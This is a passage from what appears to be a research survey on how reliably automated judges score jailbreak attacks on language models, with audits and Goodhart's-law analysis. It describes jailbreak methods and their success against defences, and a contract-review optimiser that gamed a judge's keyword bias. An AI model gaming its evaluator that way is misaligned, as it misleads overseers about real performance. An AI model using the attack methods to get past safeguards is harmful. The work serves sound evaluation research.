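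It would also be a mistake to compound the judge's 5% false-positive rate as if its errors were independent. Over 24 verdicts, that would give a target that never complied an ASR of 71%. But the paper also tested a rival attack, GALA, with the same judge and limits, and its ASR against Llama 3.1 8B was only 39%. Even if all of those successes were false, the rate of independent errors could be no higher than about 2% per reply. Either the judge's errors cluster, or its error rate is lower on this target's replies.

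Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes probably correlate, because a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others with a similar structure. They also note that their model ignores how mistakes during the search change the rest of the conversation. The attacker plans its next message using the last verdict, so the same attacker can produce different conversations under a less reliable judge. They say that measuring this effect would require swapping the judge or having people review whole conversations.

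### Accumulation and steering

A search can gain false positives through accumulation or steering. In accumulation, the judge's false positive rate stays the same, but false positives add up as the number of verdicts grows. In steering, the judge's feedback leads the search towards replies that the judge is more likely to wrongly mark as jailbreaks, so the false positive rate rises.

If f₁ is the false positive rate on the first try, f₂ the rate on the second and so on, the chance of at least one false positive against a target that never complies is

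1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_K).

If a judge mistakes 1% of failed jailbreak attempts for successes, ten failed attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false success. If the search steers toward the judge's mistakes and raises that rate by one percentage point per try, from 1% on the first to 10% on the tenth, the chance is about 43%. Both figures assume that the mistakes are independent once the rates are fixed.

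The judge's false positives could steer ATTCK-R in two ways. If the judge wrongly reports a non-severe violation, the run continues, but the verdict signals to the attacker that its approach is working. ATTCK-R also keeps a library of tactics from runs the judge marked as successful and reuses them on other behaviours, so a false success can influence attacks on unrelated requests.

A search can exploit a consistent bias in the judge, because a feature of a reply that wrongly earned a high score will earn one again. If the judge errs at random, a wrong verdict may still lead the attacker to build on a failed attempt, but the next attempt is no more likely to fool the judge.

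Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an example from outside jailbreaking. In an AI system for reviewing contracts, a judge scored a model's explanation of each problem by comparing it with a human reviewer's. A second model, the optimiser, rewrote the reviewing model's instructions to improve those scores.

The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. Without being told this, the optimiser began instructing the reviewing model to start every explanation with stock phrases full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding problems did not change. Wahi argues that an optimiser will exploit the cases where the judge and the task differ, because that is where it is easiest to raise the score.

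The evidence is thin because it comes from one author's account of systems in use. The test sets for this kind of review had fewer than 20 cases each, and no set that small can produce both percentages, so the two rates probably come from different numbers of cases. The judge was also comparing explanations rather than checking for harm. Still, the example shows that an optimiser can find a judge's bias without being told to look for it.

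Accumulation and steering require different experiments. Researchers can measure accumulation by sampling many replies to an unchanged prompt and counting the judge's mistakes. They can detect steering by taking harmless replies to the same behaviour from early and late in a search and checking whether the judge wrongly flags the late ones more often. A false positive rate measured on ordinary replies is a poor guide to the rate in a search whose replies no longer resemble them.

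### Goodhart's law

Accumulation and steering are both forms of Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 observation by Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Their basic model has a goal G, a measure M and a cutoff c, and accepts whatever has M ≥ c. A yes-or-no judge is a simple case, with M equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Here G is a reply that really is harmful.

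In the **regressional** case, selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the simplest version, M is G plus random noise, so the item with the highest M probably scored that high partly by luck. This explains why some replies that a search accepts are false positives, and it fits accumulation fairly well.

The fit is closer for graded scores than for yes-or-no verdicts. When a search keeps the highest of many scores, more tries make it select more strongly for errors that raise the score. A yes-or-no judge applies the same cutoff to every try, so in the worked example the chance that an accepted reply is harmful stays fixed for each behaviour. It is 96% for the 30 behaviours that can yield and zero for the rest. Overall precision falls because the search runs out of behaviours that can yield, and further accepted replies come from the rest.

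Selection can also cause an **extremal** failure, in which the search reaches unfamiliar cases where the measure no longer follows the goal. Researchers check a judge on ordinary replies, but a search steered by feedback may then produce long, well-organised, empty replies that the check hardly covered.

In the **causal** variant, someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. The contract reviewer's stock phrases closely match this. Good explanations often contain those phrases, but adding them doesn't make an explanation good. Numbered steps could play the same part in a jailbreak search. Plain resampling doesn't fit this variant, because it doesn't change how the target produces replies.

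The **adversarial** variant requires another agent with its own goals, so it fits most jailbreak searches poorly. The designers want real jailbreaks, and the target isn't trying to fool the judge. An attacker model rewarded for high scores fits better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure a cobra effect, after a story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

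Some variants are easier to correct for than others. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, describes the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score for its likely error. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since the measure may work well until the search leaves the familiar range. Similarly, researchers can use a judge's known error rates to estimate how many false positives will accumulate, but those rates may no longer apply once the search starts to steer toward the judge's errors.

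The damage depends on the size of the errors as well as their frequency. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are rare and the effect is weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can even be negatively related among the highest-scoring items. The result doesn't apply directly to judges, whose scores have a maximum, but it suggests that a judge's average error matters less to a search than how often it gives top marks to a worthless reply.

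### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from research on training language models. Developers improve a language model using a reward model, which scores replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. Too much optimisation can produce replies that the reward model scores highly but people like less.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised replies for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

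In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead gradually updates the language model itself to raise its proxy scores. In experiments with both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the distribution of replies has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score follows

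d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The a term describes the early gain, and the b term describes the loss that later overtakes it. If a were 1 and b were 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Choosing from more samples would lower the gold score, even as the proxy score kept rising.

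Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the loss grew more slowly. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

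They also compared their results with Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The share of any gain in the proxy score that is real is then

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. With this kind of noise, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so the noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, as the replies move away from those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect the adversarial variant, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

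### Later work on reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar behaviour in methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for reply length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

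Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at the amount of data behind the proxy. Their theory puts the largest possible real gain roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is here the allowed KL divergence, not a number of tries. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. When the data is the limit, further optimisation brings no further real improvement, and making use of twice the divergence would require roughly the square of the number of comparisons.

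To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It describes models trained on preferences, but it gives a reason to doubt that a longer search can make up for a judge trained on few examples.

### What carries over to a yes-or-no judge

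For jailbreaks, the reported ASR corresponds to the proxy score, and the rate based on careful human labels corresponds to the gold score. Here too, the gap between them grows as the search continues. In the worked example, the ASR rises from 42% to 74% between 20 and 100 tries, while the number of real successes stays at about 29.

But the real successes level off rather than fall, because the search moves on to the next behaviour once a yes-or-no judge accepts a reply. It therefore never swaps a harmful reply for an emptier one with a higher score. A search that keeps optimising a graded score, as the REINFORCE attack does, can make that swap, so it is closer to the experiments with reward models than a search that stops at the first "yes" is.

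The formulas for the gold score don't apply to jailbreak search. They describe average scores at a given distance from the original model. Their constants, a and b, come from particular reward models, so a judge's false positive rate can't replace either one. The gold standard was also a model, and these experiments leave out any mistakes it makes. A comparison between a jailbreak judge and human labellers would include such mistakes.

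Better judges help in both settings, though a long search can cancel the improvement. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the number of false successes depends mostly on the false positive rate multiplied by the number of tries. A judge with a 1% rate has a 63% chance of producing a false success within 100 tries, and a judge with a 0.1% rate reaches the same chance after 1,000. To keep that chance below 5% over 10,000 tries, the limit in Best-of-N jailbreaking, a judge must make at most about one mistake per 195,000 harmless replies.

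## What human labels show about judged successes

The calculations above assume an error rate. Measuring how many of a judge's successes are false requires people to read the replies, and several research groups had people do this in 2026. The readers confirmed 22% of the flagged replies as harmful in one audit and 94% in another. The audits differ in their attacks, their judges, and which replies the labellers saw. Which replies they saw can change the result as much as the quality of the judge.

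### An audit of 6,642 flagged replies

The 22% comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They left out commercial models, partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests. They tested five attacks on 100 behaviours drawn at random from HarmBench. Three were PAIR, Best-of-N and the REINFORCE attack, which they call GCG-REINFORCE. The fourth was plain GCG, which uses gradients to find text that makes the target likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. The simplest, direct prompting, sends the request unchanged and samples many replies.

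StrongREJECT, the small classifier by Souly and colleagues, then scored every reply from 0 to 1. Only replies above 0.5 went to human labellers. Schwinn and colleagues explain that most attempts fail, so a random sample would have used up the budget on plain refusals. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, to label the other 4,272.

The labellers read the original request and the reply, then scored the reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They judged 1,437 replies harmful and 5,205 not harmful, so StrongREJECT's precision was 22%. The paper swaps the two percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful replies, but the counts show that 22% were harmful.

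Schwinn and colleagues also tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled replies, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct prompting and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

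A different cutoff would not have helped much, as JailJudge's AUROC shows. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random guessing. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64 for plain GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE.

One would expect this order if optimising against one judge produced replies that also mislead other judges. But some of the 20 attack-target combinations had as few as 105 labelled replies, and with about 100 replies, chance alone can move an AUROC by 0.1 in either direction.

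Judge errors also changed which attack looked strongest. Against Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate (ASR), but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. Accumulated false positives would have this effect, since Best-of-N collects far more verdicts than the other attacks. The result applies only to Best-of-N scored by an automated judge alone. It doesn't show that the rates Hughes and colleagues published when they introduced the attack were too high, because they read every flagged reply.

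### Were the labellers too strict?

The labelling guidelines were fairly lenient, and a stricter standard would have lowered the precision below 22%. Labellers counted a reply as harmful even if it complied only in part, with caveats or incomplete instructions. They also ignored whether the content was accurate, so malicious code that would never run still counted.

Careless labelling is also an unlikely explanation. The hired labellers had to pass a quiz of ten examples, and when Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of their assignments, they agreed with the labellers on whether a reply was harmful in 95% of cases. Even if a tenth of the replies labelled harmless were really harmful, the precision would rise only to 29%.

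Labellers most often gave a mark of 1, the level for a reply that openly refuses and explains why. This is surprising because StrongREJECT's rubric gives refusals a score of zero, so the classifier should have flagged very few of them. Labellers may have given a 1 to incoherent or irrelevant replies, which attacks with distorted prompts can produce, because the scale has no level for them.

The classifier may also have mistaken real refusals for compliance, as another judge, WildGuard, did in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). In that study, people sorted replies into refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text. WildGuard labelled many of the refusals as compliance but rarely made the opposite mistake.

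### What "near chance" describes

The four other judges did badly on replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. Selecting only flagged replies removed almost all the harmless ones that are easy to classify, such as short refusals. The harmless replies that remained looked enough like compliance for StrongREJECT to misclassify them, so other judges are likely to misclassify them too.

For example, suppose a target gives 1,000 harmless replies, of which 900 are refusals and 100 are fluent but empty. The first judge flags 50 of the empty replies and nothing else. The second judge flags 9 refusals and 60 empty replies, so its false positive rate is 6.9%. But if 40 of those 60 are among the 50 that the first judge flagged, the second judge's false positive rate on those 50 is 80%.

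If the second judge also catches 90% of harmful replies, it will be right 92% of the time on an even mix of harmful and ordinary harmless replies, but only 55% of the time on an even mix of harmful replies and the first judge's false positives. "Near chance" therefore fairly describes how the judges did at checking StrongREJECT's positives, but not how they would do on a target's ordinary replies.

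The direct prompting results suggest that filtering replies with StrongREJECT matters more than anything the attacks do to the replies. Direct prompting doesn't disguise the request or learn from a judge, yet the HarmBench classifier scored below 50% on the replies it produced from Llama-3.1-8B. Sampling many replies and keeping the ones StrongREJECT flagged was enough to collect cases that another judge got wrong.

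Leaving out refusals does not have such a strong effect by itself. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Yujie Mu tested six judges on JailMeter-Eva, a set of 330 replies from GPT-4o mini that contains no refusals. People labelled 73 of the replies harmful, again 22%. StrongREJECT classified 93.0% of the 330 replies correctly, and its accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) imply that it wrongly flagged only 15 of the 257 harmless ones.

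A judge that always answered "not harmful" would be right 78% of the time on this set, so high accuracy can be misleading. One of the weaker judges, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were harmful. That is still far better than chance, since only about 22% of replies flagged at random would be harmful.

The comparison isn't exact, because Mu used StrongREJECT's rubric with a recent chat model instead of the small trained classifier, and GPT-4o mini probably writes more coherent replies under attack than a model with a billion parameters. But both studies included the HarmBench classifier. It came third of the six judges on JailMeter-Eva and was right 88.3% of the time on Mu's other set, which includes refusals.

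### What a sample of positives leaves out

Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Their data therefore don't show how many harmful replies it missed or how many harmless ones it classified correctly, so we can't calculate its recall or false positive rate.

A precision of 22% could come from a good judge or a very poor one. If 1% of all the replies were harmful and StrongREJECT caught 90% of them, a false positive rate of 3.3% would produce that precision. If 10% were harmful, the rate would have to be 36%.

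Flagged replies are still the right ones to read to find out how many reported successes are real. But the 22% is a share of replies, while an ASR is a share of behaviours. If a behaviour has ten flagged replies and two are harmful, the attack has succeeded on that behaviour, even though the other eight are false positives. How much false positives affect the ASR therefore depends on how the harmful replies are spread across behaviours and on whether the search stops at its first positive.

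### Does optimising for a judge produce more harm?

Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether replies became more harmful as the attacks went on. They found no clear rise in harm as labelled by humans. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, and the judges' accuracy stayed flat or fluctuated. The researchers suggest that the attacks may be optimising for noise in the judge rather than for harm.

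The filter could also explain the flat trend, as they accept in an appendix. Suppose that early in an attack, 50 of every 1,000 replies engage with the request, and 10 of those are harmful while 40 are empty. Later, 500 of every 1,000 engage, with 100 harmful and 400 empty. If the judge flags every reply that engages, people will find that 20% of the flagged replies are harmful at both stages, although the attack now produces ten times as many harmful replies. The flat trend is consistent with an attack that overcomes more refusals without making the replies that engage more likely to be harmful, so it doesn't show that the attack made no progress.

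The audit is also hard to use for comparing attacks that rely on a judge with attacks that don't. Schwinn and colleagues put PAIR in the second group, with direct prompting and GCG, and say that it judges replies only afterwards. But they also describe it as refining prompts with feedback from a safety judge, which matches the original method, so PAIR can't serve as a baseline that uses no judge feedback.

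A later attack provides better evidence that optimising for a judge's score can produce real harm. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch et al., 2026) introduced Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains an attacker model over several rounds. In each round, StrongREJECT scores the target's replies, and the attacker is trained to be more likely to produce the prompts that led to high scores. StrongREJECT also produces the reported ASR, with a cutoff of 0.8 to reduce false positives.

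One author labelled up to 100 flagged replies for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which combination a reply came from. The attacks were IHO, another trained attacker called Jailbreak-R1, and Inpainting, the untrained attacker that IHO starts from. Correcting for false positives lowered IHO's success rates, but they were still clearly above Inpainting's. If the training had only taught the attacker to exploit StrongREJECT's errors, this advantage should have disappeared.

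The most striking judge error in the paper came from Inpainting attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers, which makes the model answer harmful requests with incoherent or empty text. Only 65 replies scored above 0.8, few enough to label them all by hand. The ASR was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT and 11.7% according to the human labels, which matches 22 and 7 of the 60 behaviours used for training. Limbach and colleagues describe this as a 213% overestimate, meaning the reported rate was about three times the human one.

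Inpainting doesn't learn from the judge, so steering can't explain the gap. The method makes 128 attempts at each behaviour and counts the behaviour as broken if StrongREJECT flags any of the replies. Against a well-defended target, nearly all of those replies are harmless, so most of the flags the judge could raise would be false positives.

A single person did the labelling, so nobody knows how far another labeller would have agreed. That person read only replies that scored above 0.8, so the human rate leaves out any harmful replies that scored 0.8 or less. The rates for IHO itself are estimates from samples, while the 11.7% comes from a full count.

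### The HarmBench classifier on a fixed set of replies

Gao found much higher precision in a test on HarmBench's validation set. The set has 596 replies from many attacks and models, each labeled by three people, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The HarmBench classifier had 83.5% precision, 97.4% recall and 90.1% accuracy. These figures imply that about 270 of the replies (45%) were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of the other 326, a false positive rate of 16%.

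Gao also gave three small chat models a short grading rubric. They made the opposite kind of error, missing many harmful replies. Their precision was between 81% and 94%, but the best model caught only 65% of the harmful replies and the worst caught 6%. Gao did not tune the rubric, so its wording may partly explain the misses.

The gap between 83.5% and 22% does not show that search lowered the judge's precision, because the first figure is for the HarmBench classifier and the second is for StrongREJECT. The two studies also used different targets and labelling guidelines. HarmBench's developers built the validation set to test their classifier, and Gao notes that they did not design it to measure the success rates of particular attacks.

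The share of harmful replies alone could explain most of the gap. If only 5% of the replies in Gao's test had been harmful, the classifier's precision would have been 24% at the same recall and false positive rate. The true share of harmful replies in the attacks by Schwinn and colleagues is unknown, but they say that the vast majority of attempts failed.

Researchers could isolate the effect of search by running an attack twice with the same number of tries, once guided by the judge's verdicts and once not. Both runs would need to use the same judge, behaviours, targets and labelling guideline. People who didn't know which run a reply came from or how the judge had rated it would then label random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies.

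The main result should be each run's false positive rate. Precision would be misleading because a guided search that works should also find more harmful replies, which raises precision even if the judge has become less reliable on harmless ones.

Such a test would be affordable. Estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 labelled harmless replies per run, which would cost about $3,000 at the price Souly and colleagues paid.

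### Audits of other attacks

In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), a panel of three models decided by majority whether an attack had succeeded. Two people then checked replies that the panel had flagged and confirmed 94.2% as harmful. The 22% figure for StrongREJECT also came from checking only flagged replies, so it must partly reflect the particular judge, targets and attacks.

Other researchers labelled replies whether or not the judge had flagged them, which let them estimate all the judge's error rates. To test the in-loop judge in *ATTCK-R*, Rahman and colleagues drew 300 conversations at random from eight pairings of attacker and target, and two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled them. The judge's F1 score of 86% and estimated recall of 85% imply that about 87% of the conversations it flagged contained a violation. That figure may be slightly too high, because Rahman and colleagues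 had picked this judge as the best of three on the same conversations.

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports even better results for its in-loop judge, GPT-4, which matched the majority label of three people on 96 of 100 replies. The three people agreed with each other almost perfectly, which suggests that the sample contained few difficult cases. An attack that keeps the replies its judge scores highest may well produce more such cases.

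In-loop judges can also undercount jailbreaks. In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) had three people label a shared set of replies without seeing any judge's verdict. The people labelled 45.8% of the replies as jailbreaks, but the judge that guides the TRAP attack flagged only 32.5%. This judge gives lower scores when a prompt uses certain disguises, even if the reply is substantive, which may explain some of its misses. The HarmBench classifier was much closer to the human rate, at 41.7%, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 73.3%.

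The table compares the audits that provide enough data to estimate at least one error rate. Some of the figures are calculated from reported counts, accuracies and other scores.

| Audit | Judge | Replies labelled | Precision | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | StrongREJECT classifier | 6,642, flagged only | 22% | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Break Me If You Can* | Panel of three models | Flagged only | 94% | Unknown | Unknown |
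| *Attention-Guided Reward* | GPT-4, in-loop | 100 | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| *ATTCK-R* | GPT-OSS-20B, in-loop | 300 | 87% | 12% | 85% |
| Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh | GPT-4o-mini with added rules, in-loop | About 120 | 82% | 11% | 58% |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 596 | 84% | 16% | 97% |
| Mu, on JailMeter-Eva | StrongREJECT rubric | 330, no refusals | 81% | 6% | 89% |

These false positive rates look too high for a long search. If errors were independent, an 11% rate would produce at least one false success within ten tries 68% of the time, even against a target that never complied. But Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ran their attack three times on 30 behaviours against GPT-OSS-120B, with up to ten tries each, and the judge recorded no successes in 900 tries. The judge's errors must therefore cluster on other targets or on replies to particular kinds of attack, so a rate measured on a mixed sample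 can be far too high for one target and too low for another.

Judges can also undercount successful attacks that involve no adaptive search. The safety organisation FAR.AI tested commercial models with jailbreaks that don't adapt to the target's replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 600 human-labelled attempts, FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless replies but missed 23.6% of harmful ones. A jailbreak counts as universal there if its ASR is above 75% in at least one area, such as chemical weapons. With those average error rates, a jailbreak would have to actually work about 98% of the time to pass, so the published counts of universal jailbreaks may be too low.

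Two audits of other attacks found that judge errors inflated the ASR, but only slightly. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), five people judged the replies, and a reply counted as a jailbreak if at least three of them said it was. The human success rates were slightly below the judge's, and the ranking of the target models did not change.

*SynChain* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that operate computers. People reviewed 100 records of what the agents did, chosen without regard to the outcome, and disagreed with the judge on four, all of them false positives. *SynChain* reports no statistically significant bias (p = 0.125), but with only four disagreements, no result could have been significant at the usual 5% level.

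High average agreement between a judge and people can also hide a serious error in one part of an experiment. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used Llama Guard 3, which came close to chance in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues but agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 replies in this study. For RWKV-6, a language model with an unusual architecture, the judge's labels had given a success rate of 32.3% in a control condition, while people found one compliant reply in 17, or 5.9%. Seventeen replies are too few for a precise estimate, but even if the true rate were 25%, the judge would have overstated the control's success.

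## Re-scoring attacks with a different judge

Human labelling is the best way to find out how many reported successes are real, but few research groups can afford it for every attack and target. A cheaper check is to save the target's replies to the attacks and score them again with a held-out judge, one whose verdicts the search never used. If the search mostly exploited its own judge's errors, a judge that doesn't make the same errors should reject many of the successes.

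Mazeika and colleagues, who had warned against scoring attacks on the same metric the attacks optimise, released a smaller validation classifier alongside HarmBench's main one. An attack can use it to check its progress without calling the judge that will produce its final score.

### How to read a drop

Suppose that H of an attack's reported successes are really harmful and F are false positives. The held-out judge confirms a share t of the harmful replies and a share r of the false positives. The number of successes left is

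t × H + r × F.

The drop is therefore (1 − t) × H + (1 − r) × F. It equals the number of false positives, F, if the held-out judge confirms every harmful reply (t = 1) and repeats none of the first judge's mistakes (r = 0). Otherwise, it depends on both judges' errors.

In the earlier worked example, a search with 100 tries per behaviour reported 74 successes, of which about 29 were real and 45 false. A held-out judge that confirmed 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones would count 31 successes, close to the real 29. If it still confirmed 90% of the real ones but accepted 60% of the false ones, it would count 53. But an attack with 74 real successes would also fall to 53 if the held-out judge missed 28% of them, so the same drop can come from false successes in the first count or from a held-out judge that is too strict.

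The share r is usually much higher than the held-out judge's ordinary false positive rate, because the same replies tend to fool different judges.

The result also depends on which replies the second judge scores. If it scores only those the first judge accepted, the attack success rate (ASR) can fall but not rise. If it scores every reply from the search, it can find harmful ones that the first judge missed, but it also has as many chances to err as the first judge had.

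### A separate scorer chooses the reply

Generation Exploitation, the attack that samples 392 replies to each request, uses two classifiers. A scorer picks the most promising reply, and a judge evaluates only that reply. Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much this separation matters on their 49 replies per request from Llama 2 chat models. They first counted a request as a success if the judge flagged any of the 49 replies, then repeated the count with the judge applied only to the reply the scorer picked. The attack success rate (ASR) was only modestly lower in the second count.

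A request drops out of the second count when the judge flags at least one reply but not the one the scorer ranked highest. The flagged reply may be a false positive that the scorer rightly ranked lower, or a harmful reply that the scorer ranked too low. Either way, a small drop means that few successes depended on using the judge to select its own false positives.

This test doesn't reveal mistakes that the two classifiers share, and there may be many, because the scorer's developers trained it in the same way as the judge, on different examples from the same source. The attack also doesn't use feedback, so the result is weak evidence about searches guided by a judge.

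### A trained attacker under a second judge

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) provides a better test of steering because it trains its attacker on StrongREJECT's scores. The IHO paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, also scores IHO with the larger HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training, and compares it with Inpainting, the untrained attacker that IHO starts from.

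Both attacks made 512 attempts at each of 40 behaviours that IHO had not trained on. A behaviour counted as broken if any reply scored above 0.8. In the table, "detector" means a separate model that inspects prompts and replies and replaces harmful replies with a refusal. The last three defences are forms of extra safety training.

| Target | StrongREJECT: Inpainting | StrongREJECT: IHO | HarmBench: Inpainting | HarmBench: IHO |
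|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 53% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with detector | 30% | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | 20% | 57% | 30% | 35% |
| Circuit Breakers | 25% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Latent adversarial training | 23% | 45% | 33% | 53% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 23% | 53% | 28% | 53% |

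Under HarmBench, IHO still beats Inpainting on seven of the eight targets and ties on the other, which supports its developers' conclusion that the improvement persists on most targets. But the average gain falls from 33 percentage points under StrongREJECT to 10 under HarmBench, and on Qwen-2.5-7B the gain is a single behaviour.

A ceiling effect explains part of the shrinkage. Inpainting already scores about 90% under HarmBench on the three undefended models, which leaves IHO little room to improve. On the five defended targets, the average gain still falls from 34 points to 13.

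Most of the gain remains on the two adversarially trained models, but on Circuit Breakers it falls from 47 points to 10. IHO may have learned to produce replies from this target that StrongREJECT overrates. HarmBench may also be flagging so many of Inpainting's worthless replies as successes that the untrained attack looks stronger than it is. On this target, HarmBench counts twice as many behaviours broken by Inpainting as StrongREJECT does. Even StrongREJECT's figure for the same attack and target was three times too high in the human check on other behaviours.

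The developers' other measure, EVUS, is less likely to hit a ceiling. It averages success over every number of attempts from 1 to 512 and every cutoff from 0 to 1. The average gain on EVUS is 18 points under StrongREJECT and 13 under HarmBench, and under HarmBench EVUS improves on all eight targets. HarmBench's scores mostly lie close to 0 or 1, so under this judge EVUS mainly depends on how many attempts an attack needs. IHO needs fewer than Inpainting, even where both attacks end with nearly the same ASR.

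IHO therefore kept most of its gains on EVUS but not on ASR. IHO also beats Inpainting on the human labels, so the improvement is very probably real, though StrongREJECT's ASR may overstate its size.

### The two REINFORCE attacks

Geisler and colleagues developed two REINFORCE attacks. The main one builds on GCG and uses the same judge for the reward and the final verdict. The other builds on projected gradient descent (PGD) and uses a different judge for each.

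The REINFORCE objective roughly doubled GCG's ASR on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers, it raised the ASR from 2% to 50%. Ordinary GCG doesn't use the judge's scores in its search, so any replies that the HarmBench classifier scores too high would help the REINFORCE version more.

The new objective also substantially improved PGD, where a separate model gave the final verdict. This is some evidence that the gains don't depend on using the same judge for both the optimisation and the final verdict. But the attacks differ in their optimiser as well as their judges, and both of the PGD version's judges come from HarmBench, so this isn't a controlled test.

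During the search, the judge scores at most the first 128 tokens of a reply, but for the final verdict it scores up to 512. This counts in favour of the main attack, because a reply that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal can earn a reward during the search and still fail the final verdict.

The Circuit Breakers result needs the most caution, because this defence makes the model produce incoherent text, which some judges misclassify as harmful. HarmBench also scored plain Inpainting at 50% against Circuit Breakers, although on different behaviours and with 512 attempts at each. A direct check would be to re-score the saved replies from both versions of GCG with a judge unrelated to HarmBench and see whether the gap between the two versions stays the same.

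### How much the verdict depends on the judge

Judges can disagree widely even when no search has selected for their errors. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested Garak, an open-source program that runs collections of known attacks against a model. They collected about 23,000 replies from three targets and labelled each one with Garak's default evaluators, then again with Grok 4.1 using a general rubric. Most of Garak's built-in evaluators are simple rules, such as searches for certain phrases.

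The two labels differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In the Misleading category, they differed on 97%. Two judges guessing at random would disagree about half the time, so a figure this high suggests that the judges applied opposite criteria, or that one gave nearly every reply the same label and the other nearly always gave the opposite label.

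If two judges disagree on a share D of replies, the attack success rates they give differ by at most D, and are equal if the disagreements split evenly in both directions. Erez and colleagues found that reported scores could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator.

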